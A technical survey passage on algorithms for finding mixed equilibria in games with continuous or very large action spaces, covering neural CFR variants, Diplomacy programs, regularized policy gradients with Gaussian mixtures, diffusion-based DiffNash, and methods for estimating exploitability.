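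Deep CFR shares information between similar hands, but its network has a separate output for every action. Regression CFR takes the action's features as an input, so it can predict the regret of a bet it has never tried. Deep CFR also has to try all of a player's actions during each pass through the game tree. "Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization" predicts that this would be impractical in games with extremely many actions.

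*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes the second network. The program keeps the regret network from every iteration. At the start of each game it picks one at random, with later networks more likely, and uses it until the game ends. This reproduces the average strategy exactly, because each network leads to an information set as often as its own strategy would. Storage is not a problem, since 25,000 networks of the size above take less than 10 gigabytes.

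In a variant of limit hold'em with five shared cards, the simpler method beat Deep CFR when both used the same regret networks. Their strategies differed by 0.012 in total probability at the start of a hand and by 0.175 after five actions. The average-strategy network thus makes larger errors deeper in the tree, where it has fewer samples.

### Regret as a function on an interval

Steinberger noted in 2019 that all tests of Deep CFR had used games with three actions, and that external sampling would probably be intractable with tens of them. Steinberger suggested trying other sampling schemes, including average-strategy sampling, or having the network predict the parameters of a continuous function that gives the regret of every bet size. The program would set the function's negative values to zero and choose bets in proportion to the rest. Finding the probability of a range of bets would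 require integrating the function, so it should be easy to integrate.

The example game shows what this would look like. Suppose the $y$-player has so far played only −1 and 1, with average 0.56, and the $x$-player has earned −0.5 per round. The average regret of action $x$ is then

$$0.8x-2x^2-0.56+0.5=0.02-2(x-0.2)^2,$$

which is positive between 0.1 and 0.3. The $x$-player would draw the next action from this arch, and integrating it gives a probability of 11/16 for an action between 0.15 and 0.25. Three coefficients describe the whole strategy.

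Regret matching also has a regret guarantee when the actions form an interval. Suppose the actions $x$ lie in $[0,1]$, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and their slopes in $x$ are at most 1. The proof for finite lists carries over with an integral in place of the sum, so after $T$ rounds the integral of the squared positive regrets is at most $T$. The total regret changes by at most $T$ per unit of $x$. If its maximum is $R$, it stays positive for a distance of at least $R/T$ from that point, which contributes at least $R^3/(3T)$ to the integral. Hence $R^3\le3T^2$, and the average regret is at most $(3/T)^{1/3}$. It falls to 0.01 within 3 million rounds, compared with 72,000 for Hedge on the same interval. The remaining obstacle is learning the regret functions accurately for a large tree from noisy samples.

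Later work has mostly improved the sampling. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which appeared at about the same time as Deep CFR, tries a fixed number of the player's actions at each decision. *DREAM* (2020) learns from games it plays, without having to return to earlier positions to try other actions, and uses baselines to limit the noise. *Hierarchical Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2023) uses outcome sampling with a learned baseline because its games are long and the traversals in external sampling grow exponentially with game length. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), like the other three, still works with a finite set of actions at each information set.

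In 2026, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm wrote in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* that, to the best of their knowledge, scalable CFR for continuous action spaces "has not yet been developed". They train a policy network instead. The closest thing to a counterexample is Brown and Sandholm's 2015 program with a growing set of bets, but it stores its regrets in a table and its continuous test was a small poker game, so it does not count as scalable.

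### Short lists of candidate moves in Diplomacy

Some games have too many moves for a program to list. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write orders for all their units at the same time. Because the orders of different units combine freely, a turn can have more than $10^{20}$ possible moves (Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown, 2021, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*). In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk to each other.

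*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer, Bakhtin and Brown, 2020) trains a network to imitate human players and uses it to propose a short list of likely moves for every player. The program then runs regret matching on these lists. In each iteration it draws one move for each player and evaluates all of a player's candidates against the moves drawn for the others. To evaluate a combination of moves, it plays a few turns ahead with the imitation network and estimates the value of the resulting position. This is external sampling on a single turn, and the amount of computation depends on the length of the lists, not on the $10^{20}$ possible moves. The program ranked in the top 2% of players in anonymous games on a Diplomacy website.

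With seven players, low regret does not guarantee an equilibrium, even in the game restricted to the short lists. The lists can also omit a good move. If the network assigns a move a probability of 1%, a list of 50 independent draws omits it 61% of the time. Regret matching never computes the regret of a missing move, so the regrets it does compute can all approach zero even when switching to the missing move would gain a lot.

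A move missing from one player's set can also hurt the other player. When the $y$-player's gradient search in the example game never found −1, the $x$-player trained against an opponent who never played it, and could lose another 1.333 to that move.

Bakhtin and co-authors addressed this with a double-oracle step in their program DORA. During training, DORA looks for moves outside the list that do better against the current solution, adds them, and trains the proposal network on the result. It learned a two-player version of Diplomacy without human games and reached superhuman strength. In the seven-player game, an agent trained the same way played in a style incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. A network that learns its proposals only from self-play can therefore leave out moves that humans would make.

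## Learning a distribution over a continuous action set

The Diplomacy programs shorten the list of moves but still solve a game over that list. A program can avoid the list by representing its mixed strategy as a model it can sample actions from, such as a neural network with a random output. Memory then depends on the size of the model, and computation on the number of samples, rather than on the number of actions. It is difficult to choose a model that can represent the equilibrium and to train it against an opponent who is also learning.

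Single-agent reinforcement learning usually models a continuous action as a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation come from a network. This is enough for a lone decision-maker, who rarely needs to randomize, but it can fail badly in games. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* gives a test game in which each player picks a number from −2 to 2. A player who picks −1 or 1 receives a bonus of 1 from the opponent, and the bonus shrinks to almost nothing 0.3 away from those points. The first player also receives $(x-0.4)(y-0.4)$ from the second. In equilibrium, both players choose −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, so both averages are 0.4 and the product averages zero.

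A Gaussian centred on 0.4 earns at most 0.12 of the bonus, because most of its samples miss both −1 and 1. A narrow Gaussian next to 1 earns nearly all of it but has the wrong average, which lowers the first player's payoff by about 0.82. The best single Gaussian guarantees the first player about −0.83, although the value of the game is 0.

This failure can go unnoticed in the example game because its $y$-player also mixes −1 and 1, which there are the ends of the interval. If the program replaces any sample outside the interval with the nearest end, a Gaussian with mean 77 and standard deviation 100 gives 1 about 78% of the time and −1 about 22% of the time, which is almost exactly the equilibrium. This works only when the equilibrium actions are at the ends of the interval.

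### Points that move and change weight

The simplest model with several peaks is a set of weighted points, as in Martin and Sandholm's incremental version of double oracle. Much of the theory of such sets comes from work on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The networks play a zero-sum game in which each network's actions are its possible parameter values, and ordinary gradient training often cycles or collapses.

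Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, look for a mixed equilibrium of this game, a distribution over parameters. They use Hedge on a continuum, which they call entropic mirror descent, and prove that its error falls as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. In a second version, each player takes a trial step and then updates against the opponent's trial step, and the error falls as $1/T$ if the payoffs are exact. Both error bounds include the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the starting distribution, which is infinite when the equilibrium uses finitely many points. The bounds therefore do not cover the example game, but the earlier argument with a small box around the best action does.

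To draw from the Hedge density, Hsieh and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step uphill on the total past payoff and adds random noise. The total has a term for every past round, so the program must store samples from all earlier strategies, and the work over $T$ rounds grows as $T^2$. To avoid this, they replace each round's distribution with a running average of its samples. A round then takes little more work than ordinary training, but the average of a mixture can be a bad action. In the example game the average is $y=0.56$, and always playing it lets the $x$-player earn 0.03 instead of −0.48. Their proof covers the version that stores all the samples, but they used the averaged version in their image experiments and judged the pictures by eye.

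Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, store no history. Each player has $n$ points, and every point moves along its average gradient against the opponent's current points. Without further changes the points can collapse onto a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium. One remedy is to add noise to every step. For the maximizing player the update is

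$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j}\partial_x u(x_i,y_j)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\xi_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is a standard Gaussian draw and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. If many such points settle down, their density is proportional to $e^{\beta u(x,q)}$, where $q$ is the opponent's distribution. The pair of settled distributions is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\beta$, ignoring logarithms.

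In the example game with $\beta=100$, the $x$-player's points settle into a bell curve with mean 0.199 and standard deviation 0.05. The $y$-player's points gather near −1 and 1, on average 0.013 from the nearer endpoint. The exploitability is about 0.018, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$.

Less noise also slows learning. Suppose all the $y$-player's points start at 1 and the $x$-player's settle at 0.75, the local equilibrium that traps gradient methods. To leave $y=1$, a point must first cross a barrier where its payoff is 0.01 lower, which is easy with noise at $\beta=100$. As points leave, the $x$-player moves back towards 0.2, and the barrier between the two ends grows to 0.06 at $x=0.5$ and 0.4 at $x=0.2$. The time to cross a barrier of height $h$ grows roughly as $e^{\beta h}$, which is a few hundred at $x=0.5$ but about $2\times10^{17}$ at $x=0.2$. The points would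 therefore stop moving between the ends long before the proportions at each end were right.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues did not prove that the noisy points converge. Ma and Ying (2022) prove convergence in *Provably convergent quasistatic dynamics for mean-field two-player zero-sum games* for a process in which one player's distribution stays at equilibrium while the other's changes slowly. *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (2022) also lets one player learn faster than the other. When both learn at the same speed, *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) proves exponentially fast convergence from starting distributions close to the equilibrium. From other starting distributions, the process may not converge, since *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin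 descent-ascent flow* (2026) constructs solutions that oscillate.

The other remedy is to give each point a weight and update it with Hedge while the points move. Probability can then pass from a point at 1 to a point at −1 without crossing the hill, if some point is already near −1. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the average strategies reach any target error if the points move slowly enough compared with the weights. The proof treats the movement as a small disturbance of Hedge, and it needs either a starting distribution that covers the whole action set or a number of points exponential in the dimension. In practice, moving the points much faster works better, and they could not explain why.

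Their experiments used random polynomial payoffs on spheres of increasing dimension. Updating only the weights worked as well as updating both weights and positions in low dimensions, but much worse in high ones. This is expected, because fixed random points rarely land near the right action in high dimensions. Of 100 random points in a ten-dimensional unit cube, the expected number within 0.1 of a given interior point in every coordinate is about 0.00001. Methods that moved the points kept working, and results with 50 and 100 points were similar. The runs that updated both weights and positions did not follow the theorem exactly. They averaged only the weights over time, because averaging the positions would have required storing all of them.

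### Networks that turn noise into actions

A neural network can represent a mixed strategy without a list of points. It takes random noise as an extra input, so the same situation leads to different actions on different draws of the noise. To play the equilibrium of the example game, the $y$-player's network needs to output 1 for 78% of the noise values and −1 for the rest. An ordinary network is a continuous function, so it has to pass through the values in between, but training can make that transition very steep.

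Martin and Sandholm train such networks in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022). To their knowledge, their method is the first for general continuous-action games that allows unrestricted mixed strategies and needs no payoff gradients. Gradients are useless in games such as Blotto, where the payoff is constant except at jumps.

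The method instead estimates the gradient of a smoothed payoff. For a function $f$ and a small $\sigma$, a formula that *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* also uses is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E\,f(x+\sigma z)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\tfrac1\sigma f(x+\sigma z)\,z\Bigr],$$

where $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian draws. The right side needs only values of $f$. Suppose a player wins 1 if $x>0$ and loses 1 otherwise. At $x=-0.1$ the true slope is zero, but with $\sigma=0.1$ the smoothed slope is about 4.8, which points the player towards winning.

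Estimating the payoff gradient one coordinate at a time takes at least two payoff evaluations per coordinate, or 20,000 for a network with 10,000 parameters. *Efficient Distributed Learning in Stochastic Non-cooperative Games without Information Exchange* (2022) explains that perturbing all the coordinates at once takes a number of evaluations that does not depend on the dimension. Perturbing them together makes the estimates noisier, because each one picks up the effects of the other coordinates.

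Martin and Sandholm's *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient* (2024) applies the same idea to the players. The classical method perturbs one player's parameters at a time, so the number of evaluations grows with the number of players. The joint method perturbs all the players' parameters at once and uses the resulting payoffs for every player's estimate. In the game $xy$, suppose each perturbation is independently $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, and the slope in $x$ is estimated from pairs of opposite perturbations. Perturbing $x$ alone gives a slope of $y$. Perturbing both players gives $y+x$ or $y-x$, each half the time. The average is still $y$, but each estimate is less accurate.

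Another drawback of a randomized network is that computing the probability of a given action is usually impractical, because many noise values may lead to the same action. The most successful recent training methods rely on comparing the new strategy's probabilities with those of an old one, so they do not apply directly.

### A penalty that stops the cycling

The no-regret theorem covers the average strategy, but averaging a neural network over thousands of updates is awkward. It requires either storing old networks or training another one, as Deep CFR does. It would be simpler to play the latest strategy, which in many games circles the equilibrium. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced magnetic mirror descent, which adds a penalty that pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference strategy, the magnet. In each round the player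 chooses

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Bigl\{\langle Q_t,\pi\rangle-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^M)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\langle Q_t,\pi\rangle$ is the expected payoff of $\pi$ against the opponent's current strategy. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$ is the relative entropy, the average of $\ln(\pi(a)/\rho(a))$ over actions $a$ drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two strategies are the same and grows as they separate. The last term limits the size of each update, and the middle one is the pull of the magnet. The solution has a simple form:

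$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Bigl[\pi_t(a)\,\pi^M(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q_t(a)}\Bigr]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is Hedge. With a positive $\alpha$, the exponent makes old payoffs fade, and this is what stops the cycling. Take the coin-matching game that defeated fictitious play, with a uniform magnet. Let $a$ and $b$ be the logarithms of the two players' odds of showing heads. Near the equilibrium, where both are zero, one round gives approximately

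$$a'=\frac{a+\eta b}{1+\alpha\eta},\qquad b'=\frac{b-\eta a}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

The numerators rotate the pair and push it outwards by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, as gradient steps do in the game $xy$, and the denominator pulls it back towards the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by 1.5% per round, to 23% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Without the magnet, it grows by 64% over the same 100 rounds.

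The equilibrium of the coin game happens to be the magnet. In general, a fixed magnet leads to a different point, a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not exclusively. If the magnet is uniform, the quantal response equilibrium is the same pair of distributions that Langevin noise produces with $\beta=1/\alpha$, so $\alpha=0.01$ leaves an exploitability of 0.018 in the example game. Sokota and colleagues prove that the distance to the quantal response equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per iteration in extensive-form games, and they report results competitive with CFR on games small enough for tables.

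The remaining error can be removed by reducing $\alpha$ over time, or by moving the magnet to the point just reached and solving again. Regularized Nash dynamics, which Julien Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves the magnet and provably leads to an equilibrium. It subtracts the penalty from the payoffs in a way that keeps the game zero-sum, whereas magnetic mirror descent puts the penalty in the update. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence result is known for magnetic mirror descent, whether the magnet moves or $\alpha$ shrinks. Nevertheless, policy-gradient methods of this family have reached superhuman play in Stratego.

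### Mixtures of Gaussians

Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization (MMPO), from Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm's *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, combines the magnet with a strategy that can have several peaks. For each situation, a network outputs the means, standard deviations and probability of each of $K$ Gaussians. The player picks a Gaussian according to these probabilities and draws an action from it. Actions such as folding are extra options with no Gaussian. If the coordinates are independent, the mixture takes $K(2d+1)$ numbers for a decision in $d$ dimensions, or 105 for five Gaussians in ten dimensions.

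The penalty poses a problem, because the relative entropy between two mixtures has no formula. The relative entropy between the component probabilities, plus the weighted average of the relative entropies between matching Gaussians, is an upper bound that is easy to compute. The training loss accordingly has two parts, one for the probabilities $w$ and one for the Gaussians $\mathcal N$:

$$\mathcal L_w=-\mathbb E[\rho_w]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,w^M)-\alpha_wH(w),$$

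$$\mathcal L_{\mathcal N}=-\mathbb E[\rho_{\mathcal N}]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N\,\|\,\mathcal N^M)-\alpha_{\mathcal N}H(\mathcal N).$$

$H$ is entropy, so the last terms reward exploration, and $\eta$ is now the strength of the magnet. The $\rho$ terms come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Let $A$ be the sampled action's payoff minus the payoff a second network predicted, and let $r$ be the action's probability under the new strategy divided by its probability under the old one. Then $\rho$ is the smaller of $rA$ and $\bar rA$, where $\bar r$ is $r$ limited to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If $A=2$ and $r=1.5$, $\rho$ is 2.4 rather than 3, so raising the probability further in that update has no benefit.

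Suppose a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 produces the action 1.05, which earns more than predicted. The first loss increases the probability of choosing that Gaussian, and the second moves its mean towards 1.05. Both updates happen during self-play, and after a fixed number of updates the current strategy becomes the new magnet.

The theoretical guarantee covers only one Gaussian per player. If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu$ and $m$, their relative entropy is $(\mu-m)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the magnet pulls on the mean like a spring. In the game $xy$, the spring's stiffness is $\kappa=\eta/\sigma^2$, and the theorem requires $\kappa>1$. With $\kappa=2$ and gradient steps of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the regularized solution by 0.81, whereas plain gradient steps multiply the distance to the equilibrium by 1.005. Solving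 the regularized game exactly and moving the magnet to the solution multiplies the players' distance to the equilibrium $(0,0)$ by $2/\sqrt5$, or about 0.89. After 36 such moves, a starting distance of 0.5 falls below 0.01.

The proof generalizes this calculation to payoffs that are concave for the maximizer and convex for the minimizer. Each new solution is at least as close to every equilibrium as the magnet was, so the sequence converges, although exploitability may rise along the way. The remaining error comes from the noise in the Gaussians, whose standard deviation must stay at or above a minimum $\sigma_{\min}$. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the largest absolute second derivatives of the payoff in the two players' actions. Replacing an exact action with a Gaussian around it changes the expected payoff by at most $M_i\sigma_{\min}^2/2$, because the slope averages out and only the curvature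 remains. The final exploitability is therefore at most

$$\frac{M_1+M_2}{2}\,\sigma_{\min}^2.$$

If both second derivatives are at most 4, this is 0.04 for $\sigma_{\min}=0.1$ and 0.000004 for $\sigma_{\min}=0.001$.

The games this theorem covers have pure equilibria, so players don't need mixed strategies. For games that do require mixed strategies, the evidence for MMPO is experimental. The theorem also assumes an exact solution for each magnet, which training with samples does not provide. In the game $xy$, regularized steps with exact gradients converged to the equilibrium, while steps with gradients estimated from samples stopped at an exploitability of about 0.01.

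Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm's experiments compared MMPO with grids that had as many points as MMPO had Gaussians. In the game with bonuses at −1 and 1, a grid that misses those points never gets close to equilibrium, but MMPO does so reliably with three Gaussians. Two should be enough, but if both start above 1, neither is likely to find −1, and adding a third makes this failure less likely. On Glicksberg and Gross's game, whose equilibrium spreads over the whole interval, the grid did best with six points and got worse with more, since the entropy reward pushes probability onto every point, including bad ones. The grid did better than MMPO on $xy$, where any symmetric mixture with mean zero is an equilibrium and Gaussian noise limits how close MMPO can get.

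In continuous versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker and in a Blotto game played over three or five turns, MMPO matched or beat the final strategies of policy-space response oracles (PSRO, double oracle with trained networks) with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. With more training, PSRO got closer to equilibrium because it adds a new Gaussian strategy in every round, while MMPO uses a fixed number of Gaussians. Except in Kuhn poker, exploitability was estimated using trained opponents, and some of the Blotto estimates were negative, though true exploitability cannot be.

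### No-limit hold'em without a menu

MMPO's largest test was two-player no-limit hold'em. The program could fold, call, go all-in or draw a bet, as a fraction of the pot, from five Gaussians. Their means started between one third of the pot and three times the pot. It used no card grouping, no fixed list of bet sizes and no solving during play. Training took four days on one GPU.

In 900,000 hands against an improved version of Slumbot, the final network won 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The interval runs from about −23 to 50, so the result does not show which program is stronger. RL-CFR beat Slumbot more clearly, but it solves again during play. MMPO replaces only the precomputed strategy, and a program could combine it with solving during play.

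A poker-specific test that looks for weaknesses by playing simple replies lost about 1.623 big blinds per hand to the network. The test found no weakness, but the network may still have some.

In early training runs, later versions of the network kept beating earlier ones while doing worse against Slumbot, so self-play alone did not reveal the problem. The network had stopped sampling some bets, and its strategy for them had decayed. The researchers made the program choose a random option 1% of the time and corrected the estimates for this. They also kept the probabilities of neglected options from shrinking too far to recover. A continuous strategy can therefore still neglect part of the action set, much as a menu does, if training stops sampling there.

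### Diffusion models

A fixed number of Gaussians becomes restrictive when actions have many coordinates and the equilibrium has many separate regions. Diffusion models do not fix the number of components in advance. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, for 20 steps in the example below, until an action remains. The network learns the score, which is the direction in which the density of noisy actions increases fastest.

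Training normally requires samples from the distribution that the model should learn, and in a game nobody has samples from the next strategy. Wang, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *DiffNash*, solve this by reweighting samples from the current one. Their target is the mirror-descent update, in which a player at round $k$ moves to

$$\pi^{k+1}(a)\propto\pi^k(a)\,\exp\Bigl(\tfrac1\eta\,u(a;\pi^k_{\text{opp}})\Bigr),$$

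where $u(a;\pi^k_{\text{opp}})$ is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy. The new strategy differs from the old one only by the exponential factor and a constant. It is therefore enough to draw actions $a_0$ from the current model, add noise to get $a_t$, and multiply each term of the usual training loss by that factor:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\tfrac1\eta u(a_0;\pi^k_{\text{opp}})\Bigr)\,\bigl\|s_\theta(a_t,t)-\nabla_{a_t}\log q(a_t\,|\,a_0)\bigr\|^2\Bigr].$$

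Here $s_\theta$ is the network's output and $q$ is the known distribution of the added noise. The unknown constant multiplies the whole loss, so it does not change which network is best.

In the example game, suppose the $y$-player's model currently produces 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22, and the $x$-player plays 0.25. The $y$-player earns 0.375 by playing 1 and 0.875 by playing −1. With $\eta=1$, the training weights are 1.45 and 2.40, so a model that fits the weighted samples perfectly produces −1 about 32% of the time. The program never has to compute a density or the gradient of the payoff.

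#### Reusing old actions

Generating each new action takes 20 network evaluations, so DiffNash also reuses old actions stored in memory. When it estimates a payoff against the opponent, it weights each stored action by its probability under the opponent's current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. These probabilities take a lot of computation for diffusion models, so DiffNash replaces their logarithms with a standard lower bound and estimates the difference between the two bounds with one network evaluation per stored action. This estimate is unbiased, but the weight is its exponential, which is biased, and the difference between the bounds may not equal the difference between the logarithms. The weights, which DiffNash also caps at 10, are therefore useful approximations without a guarantee.

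In a 30-dimensional market game, reusing the opponent's actions cut network evaluations to about 66% of the usual number and hardly changed the result. Reusing a player's own past actions had a larger effect. When a player's actions become too similar, DiffNash draws about 1% of each training batch from that player's past actions. On one forest layout, exploitability rose from 301 ± 126 to 797 ± 153 without this step.

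#### What the experiments measured

In the forest game, a defender places guards and an attacker chooses where loggers cut trees. Each location has two coordinates, so each player's action has 2, 6 or 10 dimensions when there are one, three or five guards and the same number of loggers. The payoff is the number of stolen trees, minus a penalty of 4 for every logger who passes too close to a guard. Moving a guard slightly often doesn't change the payoff, so methods that follow the payoff's slope often have no direction to follow.

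The Blotto games have 6 or 10 battlefields. One version uses the ordinary payoff, and the other uses a payoff designed so that the equilibrium fills a known narrow band. Wang and colleagues compared DiffNash with three neural methods, each trained with five random seeds. One of these methods, DiffFP, combines diffusion models with fictitious play.

| Game | DiffNash | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
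| Forest 1, one guard | 80 | 217 |
| Forest 1, three guards | 122 | 315 |
| Forest 2, one guard | 264 | 314 |
| Forest 2, three guards | 301 | 500 |
| Forest 3, five guards | 528 | 566 |
| Forest 4, five guards | 623 | 777 |
| Ordinary Blotto, 6 fields | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary Blotto, 10 fields | 1.72 | 1.51 |
| Band Blotto, 6 fields | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Band Blotto, 10 fields | 0.53 | 0.70 |

(Estimated exploitability, averaged over the seeds.)

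DiffNash's headline results are reductions in exploitability of 35.6% in the forest game and 24.7% in Blotto against the strongest baseline. These figures match a comparison of total exploitability over all configurations of each game with that of the single baseline that did best overall. Against the best baseline for each configuration, the reduction in the forest game ranges from 7% to 63%. In Blotto, DiffNash is about a quarter better on the band version and slightly worse than DiffFP on the ordinary one. In the ten-dimensional forests, its exploitability is still more than 500 trees, so its strategies are better than the alternatives but far from equilibrium.

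Wang and colleagues solved the ordinary Blotto games with an exact method, double oracle on a fine grid, computing best responses with a dynamic program. It needed 21 rounds for 6 battlefields and 12 for 10, used at most 50 actions, and reached a gap below $10^{-13}$ on that grid. A learned distribution has no advantage where best responses are this easy to compute. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm likewise do not recommend MMPO for games small enough to solve with tables, where exact methods avoid sampling noise. DiffNash so far handles only games with a single simultaneous decision, so a mixture of Gaussians is the better-tested choice for long games with continuous actions.

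## Measuring how far a solution is from equilibrium

Exploitability depends on each player's best response over the full action set, and finding one is an optimization problem that may have many local optima. Most published figures for games with continuous or very large action sets are therefore estimates. Any reply an evaluator finds is one the opponent could play, so its payoff is a lower bound on what a best response would earn. A weak search therefore makes a strategy look less exploitable than it is. Showing that a strategy is close to equilibrium requires an upper bound, which only the strongest tests provide.

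### Exact best responses and two-sided bounds

In a finite game, a program can find an exact best response by working backwards through the tree. *NashDreamer* does this for trained neural networks. It queries the network at every information set to turn the strategy into a table of probabilities, then computes each player's best response in the true game, using the exact probability of every chance event.

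*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) made it practical to measure exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information sets, where one evaluation takes 30 to 90 seconds. Earlier studies had often measured it only in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em. A learner in a tiny game needs precise probabilities at a few decisions that it meets repeatedly, whereas in a large game it has to play well in positions it has never seen.

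With continuous actions, finding an exact best response requires either a convenient formula, such as the parabola in the example game, or a solver that proves its answer optimal, such as the integer programs for Blotto. The payoffs of the two players' best responses then bound the game's value from above and below, as in double oracle. If the solver stops early but has proved a limit on what any action can earn, that limit still gives an upper bound on exploitability.

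### Searching a much finer grid

A grid search gives a lower bound on a player's best payoff, but it gives an upper bound only if the payoff's slope has a known limit. In the example game, the payoff changes by at most 11 per unit of $x$. On a grid with spacing 0.001, the best reply is at most 0.0005 from a grid point, so the search underestimates the $x$-player's best payoff by at most 0.0055.

In many dimensions, a fine grid is feasible only if the payoff has a structure that makes the grid easier to search. Wang and colleagues evaluated their ordinary Blotto strategies on a grid with steps of 1/1024 of the budget. With ten battlefields, this grid has more than $10^{21}$ allocations. But the payoff is a sum over battlefields, so a dynamic program can add one battlefield at a time and find the best allocation with about five million comparisons.

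Their forest game has no such structure, so they used an evolutionary search. It keeps the ten best of 50 candidates, adds four randomly shifted copies of each, and repeats this for 20 rounds. The search tests fewer than a thousand placements, each with up to ten coordinates, so it may miss much better replies, and the forest figures are probably too low by an unknown amount.

### Best responses trained by reinforcement learning

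If one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces a single-agent problem that reinforcement learning can address. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) combined reinforcement learning with tree search and compared the results with exact values in small games. Against uniformly random play, their neural version found 86% of the exact value in Leduc hold'em and 94% in Liar's Dice.

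This kind of test produced the negative Blotto results in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*. The estimate adds the payoffs of two trained opponents, one in each role. Perfect opponents would earn zero in total against an exact equilibrium, but if training stops too early and each opponent loses 0.03, the estimate is −0.06. A negative estimate means that training found a reply worse than making no change, because each player can keep the current strategy and gain nothing. Training these opponents took up to 12 hours per run, compared with at most 4 hours for the strategies themselves.

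A trained opponent can be calibrated on games small enough to solve. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, did this for takeover auctions in which each bidder receives private, noisy estimates of the target's value. Naboulsi mixed the equilibrium with random play to produce strategies whose exploitability could be computed exactly.

| Signals per bidder | Exact exploitability | Estimate |
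|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

(Half the sum of the two players' gains.)

The estimates are good for weak strategies but too low near equilibrium. They were reliable down to an exploitability of about 0.04 with one signal, but only to about 0.10 with three. In an auction with eight signals, which is far too large to solve exactly, the estimate for the trained strategies was 0.000. Naboulsi takes this to mean their exploitability is below about 0.04, but the calibration with three signals suggests it could be higher.

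### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced a faster test for poker, called local best response, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. It plays hands against a program whose strategy it can query, and keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. After every action by the program, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

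To choose its own action, it looks one move ahead and assumes that both players will check or call from then on. Suppose the pot is $P$ and there is nothing to call. Let $f$ be the probability that the program folds to a bet of $a$, and $w$ the chance of beating the hands that do not fold. The bet is then worth

$$fP+(1-f)\bigl[w(P+a)-(1-w)a\bigr].$$

Suppose the pot is 10 and the tester would win 60% of the time against all the program's possible hands, so checking is worth 6. Suppose also that a bet of 10 would make the weaker half of those hands fold, and that the tester would beat the remaining hands 50% of the time. The bet is then worth $5+0.5\times(10-5)=7.5$, so the tester bets.

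Local best response never sees the program's cards, so its winnings are a valid lower bound on exploitability. But it is greedy and can win less than the best response. Against a program that always calls, with stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response waits for all the shared cards and goes all-in when it is ahead, which earns 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response goes all-in too early and earns 34, or 49 if it has to check or call in the first two betting rounds.

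Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs that group similar cards, and a fifth that distinguishes all cards but can bet only the pot or all-in.

| Program | Fold and call only | Also pot and all-in | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
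| All cards, two bet sizes | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

(Local best response's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the last two columns it checks or calls in the first two rounds.)

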